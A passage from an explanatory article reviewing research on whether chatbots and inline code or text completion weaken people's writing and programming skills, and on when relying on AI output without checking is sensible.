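- Quoting one sentence is a poor test of learning. Whether people understood their argument would be more relevant, and the paper doesn't report what they said about it.
- The search engine group quoted as well as the group with no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that outside help in general weakens memory.

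Weaker brain connectivity isn't necessarily bad. Kosmyna told Scientific American in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that stronger connectivity can mean deeper engagement, but it can also mean inefficient thinking or mental overload.

The quoting result is large enough to take seriously despite the small groups. But people are unlikely to remember sentences they didn't write, so the result mainly suggests that the chatbot wrote much of the text, which fits the participants' low sense of ownership. Showing that people had become worse writers would require comparing the quality of new essays written without help before and after months of chatbot use.

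### What other studies add about skill

Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wu and colleagues on tasks closer to everyday office work, including writing a welcome email and a performance review. People produced better work with AI, but the improvement disappeared when they did later tasks alone. They hadn't learned to do better work themselves, though this doesn't mean their skills declined.

In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse in the final round. Some may have asked because they were already struggling, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

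*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice that the researchers associate with AI use was correlated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the rosters of elite contests. Perhaps the strongest programmers use AI to practise more, while others use it to avoid practising. The data can't prove this because nobody assigned users to either approach.

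*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that experiments repeatedly find that people do better work with AI, but their skill without it is unchanged or weaker. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that AI is eroding learning across society, because the experiments are small and records of everyday AI use don't show what people can do alone.

### Does this apply to inline completion?

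Shen and Tamkin tested chat assistants, as did Kosmyna and colleagues, so their results bear only indirectly on software that finishes a sentence or a line of code. Shen and Tamkin suspect that autocomplete would harm learning more, because its users don't have to work out what to ask. They didn't test this, and autocomplete could instead do less harm, since users have to start the line themselves and usually get only a small piece at a time, whereas a chat assistant can do the whole task from one request.

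*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct test of code completion. Programmers built a simple web server, some of them with GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly offered inline suggestions. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. The study measured speed and did not test what they could do without Copilot afterwards.

A suitable experiment would randomly assign learners to inline completion, a chat assistant or no AI, and test them all unaided a few weeks later. For email, the learners might be people writing in a second language. Inline suggestions could teach them natural phrases by repetition, or could remove their need to recall phrases on their own.

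### When relying on the software is sensible

People often depend on tools without harm. Few office workers do long division by hand, and most people wouldn't call trusting a calculator over-reliance. Checking also takes time, and losing that time can be worse than the errors it prevents.

Suppose checking an AI-drafted email takes 30 seconds and always finds any error, and an error that gets through wastes 10 minutes. If one draft in a hundred is wrong, sending drafts unchecked wastes an average of 6 seconds per draft, so checking isn't worthwhile. If one in ten is wrong, the average is 60 seconds, and checking saves time. In the first case, someone who sends 1,000 drafts unchecked accepts all ten wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 100%, but loses 100 minutes to errors instead of spending more than eight hours on checks.

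An over-reliance rate therefore doesn't show by itself that people are behaving foolishly. Whether they are depends on how often the software is wrong, how serious its errors are, and who has to deal with them. A sender who saves 30 seconds may waste 10 minutes of the recipient's time.

Ibrahim and colleagues partly accept the comparison between language models and calculators. Losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are highly reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill. Language models are less reliable, they argue, and people use them for writing, reasoning and judgement, skills they also need to evaluate the model's answers. This is a good reason for caution about automating whole drafts, but it applies much less to a phone keyboard completing a single word.

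Better models make fewer errors, which strengthens the case for relying on them. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the remaining errors may be harder to detect because the output is more convincing. A model's accuracy alone therefore isn't enough to decide whether people should check its work.

The best evidence would come from testing whether people adjust how much they check. Researchers could give some people software that is right 99% of the time and others software that is right 70% of the time, let both groups get used to it, and vary how serious an error is. People who rely on the software sensibly should check more when errors are common or serious. If people accept 95% of the suggestions in every condition, they are over-relying on the weaker software, even if the same habit works well with the better one. Researchers should also record whether people open the sources or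 reread the text, because click data doesn't show whether someone checked a suggestion before accepting it.

Studies of over-reliance would also need a comparison group working without the software. If people produce better work with it, relying on it helps overall, although they may still accept too many errors of a particular kind. If they produce worse work with it, relying on it isn't justified, even if the software is dependable.

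Losing a skill matters more if the tool might become unavailable, and companies do withdraw such tools, as Microsoft did with Excel's COPILOT function. It also matters which skill people lose. A programmer may never again need to write routine code by hand, but someone has to find the mistakes in AI-written code, and the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind in that skill.
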